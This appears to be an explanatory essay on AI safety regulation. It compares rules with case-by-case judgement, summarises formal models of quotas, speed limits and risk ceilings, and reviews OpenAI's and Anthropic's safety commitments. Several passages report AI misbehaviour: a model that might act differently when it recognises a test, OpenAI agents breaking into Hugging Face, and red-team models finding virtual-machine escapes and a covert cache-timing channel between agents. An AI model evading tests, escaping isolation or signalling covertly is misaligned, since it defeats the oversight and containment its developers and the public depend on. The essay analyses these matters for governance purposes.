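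An outsider could check whether a named evaluator ran a named test before an AI model's release and whether the score was below the limit. It is much harder to check whether the developer weighed all its evidence well. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case could not tell whether the safety case had influenced a release decision. Verification also matters for time inconsistency, because company B has no reason to slow down if it cannot find out whether company A runs its test.

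This argument assumes that outsiders have access to the relevant facts. If nobody outside the company can see how its staff use a model, a rule about internal use is no easier to check than a case-by-case judgement. The argument also assumes that meeting the rule's condition is a good sign of safety. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during those tests, so the cars passed. An AI model that recognises a test might also pass by behaving differently during it, even if nobody at the company intended this.

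### Blocking harmless models and missing dangerous ones

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the philosopher Frederick Schauer illustrates a drawback of any rule with a restaurant that bans dogs because they annoy customers. The ban is *over-inclusive* because it keeps out well-behaved dogs, and *under-inclusive* because it doesn't keep out noisy people. If the owner made an exception whenever a dog seemed harmless, they would be judging each case instead of following a rule.

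A capability threshold has the same faults. If a developer must withhold any model that scores well on questions about making pathogens, it will withhold some that have only memorised a textbook. It may also release a model that scores badly but is very useful to an expert. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Haldane and Madouros calculated that a leverage ratio of about 4 percent would have minimised the two kinds of error together for the largest banks, but that the banks would have needed a ratio above 7 percent to guard against failure in the crisis.

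A rule's errors matter only in comparison with those of case-by-case judgement. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of the next 100 models are dangerous. A rule would block 20 harmless models and release 1 dangerous one, while the developers' own judgement would block 5 harmless models and release 3 dangerous ones. If blocking a harmless model does 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous one does *L* units, the total harm is 20 + *L* under the rule and 5 + 3*L* under judgement. The rule is better if *L* is more than 7.5. Nobody has such counts for AI, but for harms as grave as an epidemic, a rule can block many harmless models and still be worth having.

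In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a *rule* requires before people act, while a court or regulator decides what a *standard*, such as "reasonable care", requires afterwards. Rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules are worth writing for situations that recur often. Kaplow also pointed out that rules cover cases they shouldn't because they are simple, not because they are decided in advance, since lawmakers can write a rule with as many exceptions as a court would make.

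Only a few companies release the most advanced models, and they do so infrequently, so by Kaplow's reasoning a standard might cost less than a rule. But a court that decides after an epidemic what the developer should have done is too late to prevent it. To prevent such harms, a regulator would have to apply the standard before each release, judging every case with little evidence.

### Following a rule when breaking it looks better

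The philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued in 1956 that someone who follows a rule for its good consequences should not obey it when breaking it would have better ones. He imagined a rule that gives the best result in 99 percent of cases. If we have worked out the consequences, fully trust our own impartiality, and know that this case is one of the exceptions, Smart thought it would be monstrous to obey the rule anyway. He called such obedience "rule-worship".

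A developer will rarely meet Smart's conditions. It can't know that a release is an exception if nobody can estimate the probability of failure, and it has little reason to trust its own impartiality when it profits from the release. Smart accepted rules of thumb for people who lack time or may be biased. But his objection still applies to company A, which may be right that skipping the test would be better on date 2.

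Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, offered a fuller reply in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). He described Ann, who comes home exhausted and hears of an investment that she must accept or refuse that night. She refuses without weighing its merits because she is too tired to trust her judgement. She has what Raz called an *exclusionary reason*, a reason not to act on certain other reasons, however strong they seem. Similarly, a developer facing a launch date may have good grounds for not acting on its latest favourable risk estimate, even if it can't find a mistake in it.

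Ann's reason disappears if she is well rested, so it doesn't help with A, whose judgement on date 2 is not faulty. Raz's account of promises is more useful for cases like A's. He thought that a promise also excludes some reasons for breaking it, such as finding something slightly better to do. If B has given up a lead because A promised to run the test, A owes B more than a new calculation of whether the test is worth running. This gives A a moral reason to keep its word, but B would be unwise to rely on that alone.

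An exclusionary reason need not exclude every consideration. Raz later distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds twenty-nine whole numbers and one fraction and gets a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only slightly. A total that is off by thousands may go unnoticed until someone repeats the whole sum. People can therefore correct clear mistakes in a rule without reconsidering every case.

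One such rule is a default against release that only named evidence can lift. For a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, that evidence might be an outside evaluator's finding that the test was invalid or that the model passes the single-failure test described earlier. Lost revenue, a rival's rumoured progress and a new internal risk estimate would not count. This partly answers Smart's objection, because the developer can act on the plainest exceptions. The developer will still sometimes withhold a model when releasing it would have been better.

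### Rough commitments, revised often

A developer that waits until it knows enough to write a good rule may wait too long. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that mature risk management for AI could take decades. He recommends that companies treat safety commitments as they treat their products, by publishing a rough version early and improving it as they find problems. Some people would instead stop AI development until risk management matures, and others would postpone regulation.

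Karnofsky has in mind *if-then commitments*, under which a developer must delay development or release if a model has a certain capability and certain safeguards are not in place. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that people can adopt these without agreeing on whether the danger is near. Someone who thinks no model will reach the threshold for twenty years loses little by accepting the commitment now. Karnofsky expects early versions to be vague and poorly justified. He suggests that critics pay less attention to these flaws than to how often a company revises its commitments and whether it lists and eventually resolves open questions.

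This is good advice for learning what a rule should contain, but it conflicts with the reasons for being bound. If A can revise its commitment at any time, B has no reason to rely on it, and A can revise it just when keeping it becomes burdensome. Frequent revision could then mean either that A is learning or that it is backsliding. One solution is to let a company tighten a commitment immediately but loosen it only for models whose development has not yet begun. A could then shorten the test for its next model but not for the one B has already responded to. A named exception would cover a test that turned out to be invalid.

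Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulators begin with broad principles, such as keeping risk to an acceptable level, and move towards specific rules as good practice emerges. They argue that specific rules easily fail when the risks are poorly understood, and that developers know more than regulators about which safety measures work. They acknowledge that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so they want regulators to oversee developers closely, perhaps from permanent desks in the developers' offices. They are unsure whether these incentives are a reason to prefer rules or principles, because a company may interpret a principle to suit itself but may also exploit loopholes in a rule.

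Principles make sense for harms that nobody yet knows how to test for. They are less suitable for grave harms that testers have already identified, because "acceptable level" leaves open the question people cannot agree on. Somebody would have to settle it for each release, with little evidence and a launch date approaching. For these harms, even a rough threshold that outsiders can check is a better start. Schuett and colleagues accept that regulators can already write some requirements as specific rules, such as what information developers must report about their models. Such reports would also help regulators see which thresholds are too high or too low.

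## What do formal models say about rules set before the danger is known?

A regulator who sets a threshold before a model exists knows less about the technology than its developer and cannot predict what the developer will learn later. Some economists have studied which rules work best in this case by applying maximin to rules instead of releases, and they recommend the rule whose worst result is least bad. Unlike a developer who follows plain maximin, the regulators in these models use some probabilities and prepare for the worst only where they have none.

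### A charge and a quota

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study one regulator and one firm. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and both sides start with the same probability that it is harmful. Events then happen in this order:

1. The regulator announces what the firm must pay if it stops at each level of development.
2. The firm decides whether to take part.
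3. As it develops the technology, the firm privately learns about the danger and decides at each level whether to go on. It cannot undo what it has developed.

The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn, if anything, or how quickly. But it knows that, whatever the evidence, the firm will want to go at least as far as the regulator would, for example because other people bear much of the harm.

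Suppose, with invented figures, that the technology is as likely to be harmful as beneficial, and that the firm takes it to level *l*. If it is beneficial, the firm and the regulator each gain 10*l*. If it is harmful, the firm loses *l*², and the regulator, which counts the damage to everyone, loses 4*l*². The regulator's expected payoff is 5*l* − 2*l*², which is highest at level 1.25. The firm's is 5*l* − 0.5*l*², which is highest at level 5. Without restrictions, the firm would go to level 5, where the regulator expects to lose 25.

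Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the rule with the best worst-case result combines a fixed charge for taking part with a hard quota, and adds no further charges below the quota. The quota is the level at which the sum of the two payoffs, 10*l* − 2.5*l*², is highest, which here is level 2. The charge is 8, the firm's entire expected gain from going to that level. The regulator gets 2 from the technology and 8 from the charge, so it can count on an average of 10.

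No rule can guarantee the regulator more than 10 on average, because the firm may learn nothing. In that case the two sides together can expect at most 10, and the firm will not take part at a loss. The quota rule guarantees the regulator at least 10 on average. A firm that stops before the quota has received bad news, and the regulator, which is more cautious, also prefers that it stop. A firm with good news stops at the quota, as it would have without the news. For example, if the firm discovers the truth at level 1, it stops there when the technology is harmful and goes on to level 2 when it is beneficial. The regulator then averages 16, including the charge.

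The proof depends on the firm always being keener to continue than the regulator. If a firm might stop because it ran out of money, the regulator would learn nothing about the danger from an early stop, and a good technology could be wasted.

Without a quota, the worst case is a firm that slowly grows more confident because no disaster has happened. At every level it is just confident enough to continue, although the regulator would stop on the same evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator's losses can grow without limit in this case. An AI developer with a clean record could easily be such a firm. A hard quota also stops a firm with excellent evidence of safety, but the regulator cannot reliably distinguish that firm from the overconfident one with any schedule of charges. A regulator that also learns can adjust the quota, but only in response to its own evidence.

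The charge is harder to accept for grave harms, because money is poor compensation for something like an epidemic. In the example, the quota of 2 is above the 1.25 the regulator would choose for itself, because the revenue makes up for the extra risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow revenue to count for less, and as its weight approaches zero, the quota falls towards 1.25.

### A limit on speed

People can also learn about a technology by waiting, as when a side effect takes years to appear. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add this to the model. In each period the firm chooses a level, which it can later raise but never lower. The regulator no longer counts revenue. It has some evidence of its own but doesn't know what else the firm learns. It also doesn't know exactly what the firm wants, only that the firm gives gains more weight relative to harms than the regulator does.

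The rule that performs best in the worst case is now an *adaptive speed limit*, which caps the level in each period and changes as the regulator learns. The regulator sets each cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own evidence.

The example's payoffs can be applied to two periods, with a highest possible level of 3 and no discounting of the future. If nobody will learn anything, the regulator caps the level at 1.25 in both periods. The first cap should be lower if a study between the periods will show whether the technology is harmful. If it is harmful, the first-period level does damage in both periods, because nobody can reverse it. If it is beneficial, the firm can go to level 3 in the second period whatever its first-period level. The expected total payoff is 5*l* − 4*l*² + 15, where *l* is the first-period level, so the best first cap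 is 0.625, half the cap without a study. After the study, the regulator raises the cap to 3 if the technology is beneficial and leaves it at 0.625 if it is harmful.

The proof resembles the earlier one. The regulator cannot guarantee more than it would achieve by controlling the technology itself, because the firm may know nothing the regulator doesn't. If a firm keener than the regulator stays below the cap, it has either received bad news or expects news worth waiting for. Either way, its restraint helps the regulator.

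Koh and Sanguanmoo also ask whether the regulator would want to change the rule partway through. They call a rule time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, no other rule for the remaining periods would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. When there are finitely many levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that is both time-consistent and best in the worst case. A regulator that used the same caps but charged firms for stopping short of them would keep the worst-case guarantee, but a firm with bad news might keep developing to avoid the charge. Once development was under way, the regulator would do better to drop the charge, so firms could not trust it to keep the rule.

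This makes speed limits attractive to a legislature that cannot bind its successors. But a developer that set its own speed limit would still want to exceed it, just as company A wanted to skip its promised test once company B had slowed down. That problem doesn't arise in this model because the model has no rival, and a regulator with society's interests applies the limit.

### The probability that remains

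Both models require the regulator to start with a probability that the technology is harmful, and to know how much harm each level would do. They assume the worst case only about what the firm may learn or want, and use an ordinary expected-value calculation for the danger itself. In the first example, the quota is 8 if the probability of harm is 20 percent, 2 if it is 50 percent, and 0.5 if it is 80 percent. People who cannot agree on the probability therefore cannot use the theorem to agree on a quota.

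They could still agree on the form of the rule, because all three probabilities lead to a hard cap that only the regulator's own evidence can raise, with no penalty for stopping early. This supports the earlier suggestion that a developer's new internal risk estimate should not be enough to lift a default. But the theorems assume a single starting probability. A regulator who accepts a range would first have to choose among the criteria for such ranges, and neither paper shows that a speed limit would still be the best rule.

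### Promising a ceiling and a deadline

Time can also make a technology safer if researchers use it well. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a regulator can limit both danger and delay without knowing how productive safety research is. Gan starts from an August 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One option in the proposal would let each leading AI company run an existential risk of at most, for example, 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors. This limit is a *risk ceiling*, a cap on the probability of catastrophe that a developer may cause in a stated period.

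In the model, a developer divides its *compute* (its chips and the data centres that run them) between serving customers, making AI models more capable, and doing safety research. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces the danger of every later AI model by the same proportion. The regulator knows how dangerous each AI model would be without that knowledge, but must choose a rule before finding out how much knowledge a month of research produces.

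Gan takes most of the numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan assumes that, at full speed, 18 months pass between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, and that people have a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI during that time. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so each level of capability can arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed. Gan sets the "fitted" productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the chance of losing control from 75 percent to 40 percent.

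The central calculation takes four steps:

1. Without safety knowledge, the last model would have a *hazard*, or rate of catastrophe, of 2.82 a month, which means an average wait of about 11 days. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The hazard is about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Cutting it by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. At the fitted productivity, with all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. The whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months (the product of the rounded figures is slightly lower).
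4. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months. Research that is less productive takes proportionally longer, so its productivity must be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value.

If the regulator cannot rule out a lower productivity, no rule can guarantee that both promises are kept. The 0.57 figure is optimistic because it assumes that safety research gets all the compute for 30 months, leaving none for developing the models.

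A policy that Gan calls learn-then-replay works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. The developer does only safety research in the first year, then follows its full-speed development schedule a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of the compute instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether some other policy would work.

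At a productivity of 0.69, this policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. That figure depends on assumed inputs, and the 75 percent chance at full speed is itself an assumed input. The two figures are also based on different productivities. At the fitted productivity, the chance is 2 percent under this policy and 75 percent at full speed.

Customers would get no services for 30 months, but they would lose only 13 percent of the value of five years of services, because the model assumes that services grow enormously later. If the regulator could rule out anything below the fitted productivity, the smallest loss to customers under this type of policy would be 4.1 percent, with an 8 percent risk remaining. Better evidence about safety research would therefore greatly benefit customers.

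A monthly ceiling also limits total risk less than it seems to. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month for 30 months, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 60 percent. Gan's ceiling would allow a chance of up to 77 percent. The simulated risk is much lower because the hazard reaches the ceiling only at the end.

### Six rules compared

The ceiling is one of six rules in the AI Futures Project's paper. The others include minimum shares of compute, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, and a requirement that researchers use AI models that are several months old.

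| Rule | What it fixes | What it lets vary | What someone must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | The division of compute, and so the dates of progress | Risk | How the developer classifies its compute |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | The length of the pause | Risk | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | The length of the pause | Risk | That capability research stops and "safety" compute does safety research |
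| Older models for AI research | The age of the models that researchers use | Risk | Which models they use |
| More safety compute, taken from customers | Capability research at its usual share, with no delay | Risk | How the developer classifies its compute |
| Risk ceiling | The monthly hazard | Delay | The hazard itself |

A rule about compute stays on schedule even if safety research achieves little, whereas a ceiling causes longer delays when that research is less productive. In Gan's simulations, the ceiling causes a delay of 12 months at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half that level and 52 months at a quarter, so the regulator would probably have to abandon either the ceiling or the deadline.

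Slower development can increase the danger, since people spend longer with each risky model. If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares that delayed development by a year would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring older research models would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of that delay comes late, when the models are most dangerous. Across ten versions of how safety research might work, Gan found that minimum shares always lowered the risk, by 15 to 71 points. The ceiling lowered it by as much as 74 points in some versions but raised it by as much as 24 in others.

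The last column of the table matters most when nobody agrees on the probability of failure. A ceiling requires assessors to estimate that probability every month. Compute is easier to measure, but developers may not keep suitable records of its use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that Anthropic based its estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety on best-effort labels for a single week.

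### The rule with the least regret

That paper drops the ceiling and uses minimax regret to choose fixed shares of compute. The regulator must choose before knowing which of 13 possible accounts of how safety research works is true. Regret is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the best choice the regulator could have made knowing the true account. In the main case, customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and the 12-month deadline still applies.

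The answer depends on whether customers can immediately use the compute that capability research no longer needs at the end. If they can, they lose a lot from delay, and the rule takes the extra safety compute from them. If they cannot, the rule also cuts capability research, from 50 to 41 percent of compute.

In the ten versions where safety work does not also make models more capable, the chosen shares are within 0.15 points of the best ones. Uncertainty about productivity makes little difference here, although it determined the result in the other model. The two results are compatible because weak safety research can make a guarantee impossible without changing which feasible rule is best.

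A rule can have low regret and still leave a high risk of catastrophe. If the danger continues after development ends and customers can use the freed compute, the chosen rule leaves a 99.25 percent chance of catastrophe. Its regret is small because a fully informed regulator with the same limits would do hardly any better. The comparison also covers only fixed shares. With the baseline version known, the best fixed shares funded by customers leave a risk of 57.7 percent, and varying the shares to put more safety research early lowers it to 51.0 percent at the same cost.

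The largest regret, 5.9 points, occurs in versions of the model where safety research also speeds up capability. Such research delays progress less and burdens customers less, so an informed regulator could justify more of it. Gan finds that knowing whether research has this effect would eliminate the regret, while knowing whether safety research is weak would leave it unchanged.

### Relaxing the assumptions

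These are recent working papers about simplified worlds. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations, and reports checking all of it. Readers can verify the 17-month calculation by hand, but the simulated risks are harder to check.

The most doubtful assumption is that the regulator knows the hazard. Gan reports that the minimum productivity stays at 0.57 if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25, 10 or 5 percent instead of 75, but only because the ceiling falls in proportion. A real ceiling would probably stay where the law had put it. With a fixed ceiling and a hazard ten times higher, the developer would need almost ten more months, and the minimum productivity would be 0.90. With a hazard ten times lower, the minimum would be 0.25. The formula still holds in these cases, but a regulator that doesn't know which one applies cannot tell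 whether its promises are feasible.

The model also assumes that knowledge from early safety research protects all later models. If half of that knowledge became useless as capability grew, learn-then-replay would need higher productivity than the fitted value. The policy works only if the developer obeys the rule and doesn't label capability research as safety research. The minimum of 17.2 months holds even if the developer cheats, because cheating could only slow the safety work.

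The model represents the rival only as a fixed 12-month limit on delay. If the regulator could delay for only six months, the minimum productivity would rise from 0.57 to 0.72. A rival that sped up in response to the rule would shorten the limit further, but Gan leaves races between developers to a separate paper.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit faces a similar difficulty. If the regulator could not control a second firm, stopping the first at the cap might give the second the lead, and the proof does not cover that loss. The regulator must also be able to observe the level it caps. For AI, the 2024 paper suggests the amount of computation used in training as one measure. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation, so a regulator would have to lower such a cap regularly to keep the same limit on capability.

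## What do AI developers' safety commitments require?

AI developers rarely attach a probability to their safety commitments, but most of these commitments still depend on someone judging how likely a harm is. The company may make that judgement when it chooses a threshold, interprets a test, or decides that its safeguards are good enough. Outsiders can most easily check commitments that can be applied without such a judgement.

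### If-then commitments

The most common form of safety commitment is the if-then commitment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Karnofsky's worked example for the Carnegie Endowment concerns a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold, which he calls a *tripwire*, if its advice would give a malicious person "a substantial chance" of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined person would "reliably fail" to get such advice, and may keep it only if terrorists would be "highly unlikely" to obtain the weights.

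All three phrases describe a likelihood without giving a number, so someone has to decide, for example, whether a one-in-ten chance of making the weapon is "substantial".

Karnofsky describes an ideal experiment for measuring that chance. Capable people without expertise would try to make the weapon, some with the model's help and some without it. Nobody could run this safely, but researchers could use a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties. They could also have a human expert stand in for a future model by answering participants' questions online, to learn which steps are hardest.

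Most testers use tests that take less effort than the real task, such as easier questions. A model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may only have memorised similar answers. A developer can therefore leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest the model is getting close. The size of the buffer depends on how much the developer thinks a test could understate the danger.

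OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, *High* and *Critical*, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In biology, a model is *High* if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. It is *Critical* if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

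OpenAI may not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards. As of April 2025 it had not specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

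As an exception, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. This exception is better than a general right to respond to competition. In the earlier example of companies A and B, B would still have a reason to take its time, because A could skip its test only if B had rushed. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold, and one of them requires it to judge the risk.

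At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. This arrangement is fairly typical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that companies keep discretion at key decision points and that most lack mechanisms for independent oversight of their safety decisions.

### From a test score to a release

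OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" set in advance. The advisory group then makes a "holistic judgment" based on the scores and other evidence. It can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a *deep dive*, such as a laboratory study.

In an invented example, one test has 200 questions about laboratory procedures that went wrong, and its indicative threshold is 70 percent. The model answers 134 correctly, or 67 percent. If the questions are a fair sample of such problems, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 60 to 74 percent.

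The score is below the threshold, so the group may conclude that the model is not High and recommend no further action. However, OpenAI treats one round of testing as a lower bound on the capability users might later get from a model, so the group may prefer a deep dive. Suppose 20 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task with the model and 20 attempt it without. Six succeed with the model and three without it. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −10 to 40, so the model may not help or may help a lot.

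The group still doesn't know whether the model is High. What happens next depends on the default.

| Default | Result for this model |
|---|---|
| Not High until the evidence shows that it is | Release without the safeguards for High models |
| High until the evidence shows that it is not | No release until those safeguards are sufficient |
| High if the score is within 10 points of the threshold | No release until those safeguards are sufficient |

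A score of 45 percent would have led to release under all three defaults, because even the top of its interval would be below 60 percent. The default matters for models close to the threshold, and a company whose models keep improving will eventually have such a model. The framework doesn't specify which default applies to High. It describes what the advisory group "can" or "may" conclude.

OpenAI's framework is stricter about safeguards. The group recommends deployment if it is "confident" that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. Otherwise, it can ask for more evidence or better safeguards. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous advice, and all of them fail. By the rule of three, the success rate could still be as high as 1 percent, even if real attackers are no better than the testers. OpenAI sets an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but someone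 has to decide whether 1 percent is low enough when an attacker can try thousands of times.

OpenAI can therefore release a model without special safeguards when results about its capability are unclear, but should hold the release back when results about its safeguards are unclear. This gives an executive who wants to release the model a strong reason to argue that it falls below the High capability threshold. OpenAI could remove most of that incentive by treating borderline models as High.

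In August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI applied its strictest controls to Astra and monitored all use of the model with tools. If the monitoring raised an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to show that the alert was false. If they could not, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI's framework also supports treating a model that might be Critical as dangerous, since it requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical.

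### Training without the internet

Some commitments don't depend on a test score. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that the responsible approach is to train frontier models with "no live internet access". It had cut off access after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Models now learn to browse on stored copies of web pages.

This rule prohibits live access during training, even if a researcher shows that a particular model is probably harmless. An inspector with access to the computers could check for a connection without estimating any risk.

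OpenAI had to judge the likelihood of failure before adopting the rule, and it will have to do so again before lifting it. It bases the rule on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. It plans to keep the rule until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that it did not say what those safeguards would be. OpenAI can therefore lift the rule whenever its own view of the risk changes.

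A model may also find an unintended connection. OpenAI had teams of its models search for ways out of the training environment. They found previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape from virtual machines, the simulated computers that isolate a model's work. They also found that agents could signal to each other by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

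In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its…* (2026), OpenAI said the models found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity". The statement leaves open whether a model could reach the internet with difficulty, or reach it and be caught. The prohibition requires no estimate of the chance that a model will do so, but its protection depends on that chance being small.

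### Fourteen days or ninety

In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period during which a newly trained model that advances the frontier may not help with research on future models, except for safety work. Anthropic can change the rule, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company may lengthen the period, as Global News reported. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical account of the proposal, adds that he would let a qualified agency extend that wait.

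The wait is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help build better ones, which then do the same. METR found in November that AI was helping Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. If each new model helps build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait allows six, and a 90-day wait allows four. Fourteen days is therefore a very weak limit on the number of generations, though it gives people time to study each model. Older models can continue to help with the research during the wait.

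A 14-day delay can be checked without estimating a probability, but someone has to decide whether a model "advances the frontier" and whether a project is safety work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, could make it both safer and more useful. The exemption for safety work is still sensible, because delaying safety research could leave people using dangerous models for longer.

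If tests during the 14 days are inconclusive, researchers may still use the model when the period ends. A waiting period therefore gives people a chance to find a danger but does not require anyone to show that there is none. Under Amodei's proposed law, the agency would have to act to prolong the wait.

The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei proposed for legislation. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, lists the others:

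- companies would have to assess the risks before training or deploying powerful models
- government-approved testing and outside audits could block unsafe models
- independent evaluators inside the companies would have "employee-like access"
- companies could not train or deploy more capable systems without meeting matching safety standards.

Anthropic had already proposed in June that a government agency should be able to block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the plan would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Anyone with the company's records could check these figures. Deciding whether a risk is "unacceptable" would still require judgement, but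 an agency would decide instead of the company that profits from the release.

Amodei models the agency on the US aviation regulator, but an AI agency would have to start without the detailed development objectives that aviation has refined over decades. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei doesn't consider how to control the officials, and that large companies would end up writing the rules. Congressman Greg Casar thinks the plan is too weak and wants to ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A ban would remove the need to estimate the risk of each release, but someone would have to decide which systems people cannot control.

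### Safety cases before training

OpenAI divides its work on a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. It also uses safety cases to decide whether frontier training and evaluation can go ahead. The burden of proof is on its staff, so training waits by default if they cannot make the case.

The review assesses whether all the protections together are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". During training, when OpenAI is less sure what a model will do, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees or customers give the model wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour. Monitoring works best when a model writes down what it intends to do, because a model that writes that it plans to cheat is easier to catch.

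The strictness of this burden of proof depends on how reviewers interpret "sufficient". Two reviewers could read the same red-team report, agree that the models found no easy way out, and disagree about whether a difficult way out is reason enough to stop. Unlike in Britain, no regulator has to accept the case. The Safety Advisory Group may review the decision and a board committee may oversee it, so the company still judges its own argument.

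### A common limit for all developers

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. He would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models read and write text in pieces called tokens. For a text of *N* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next,

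log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*

Lower values mean better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.37 would score 0.99, and one that gave 0.47 would score 0.76.

On OpenAI's main evaluation set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Below 0.8, models began to show what Pachocki calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and at about 0.76, a model began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more such capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

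This makes perplexity attractive as a trigger. A limit on perplexity could stop a model before anyone knew what it could do, whereas a capability threshold can stop only a model with an ability that somebody thought to test. Developers could apply the limit without estimating how likely those unknown abilities were to cause harm, but they would need that estimate to choose the limit, because a limit of 0.74 would stop development sooner than one of 0.70 and so give up more benefits.

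Pachocki gave neither an initial limit nor a starting date, according to do Rosario (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 was extrapolated from earlier models and is not a limit he proposed. His example of a milestone for lifting a limit was a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Developers would still have to agree on how well the successor must work and who would judge it.

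Pachocki acknowledges weaknesses in the measure. Companies train and test on different data, and OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so another company's 0.76 could mean something different. Training a model to reason step by step can also make it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could stop just short of the limit and keep improving the model by other means. Pachocki also wants other measurements, which would help, but each would need its own limit.

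### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which include large-scale harm to public health or safety. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply.

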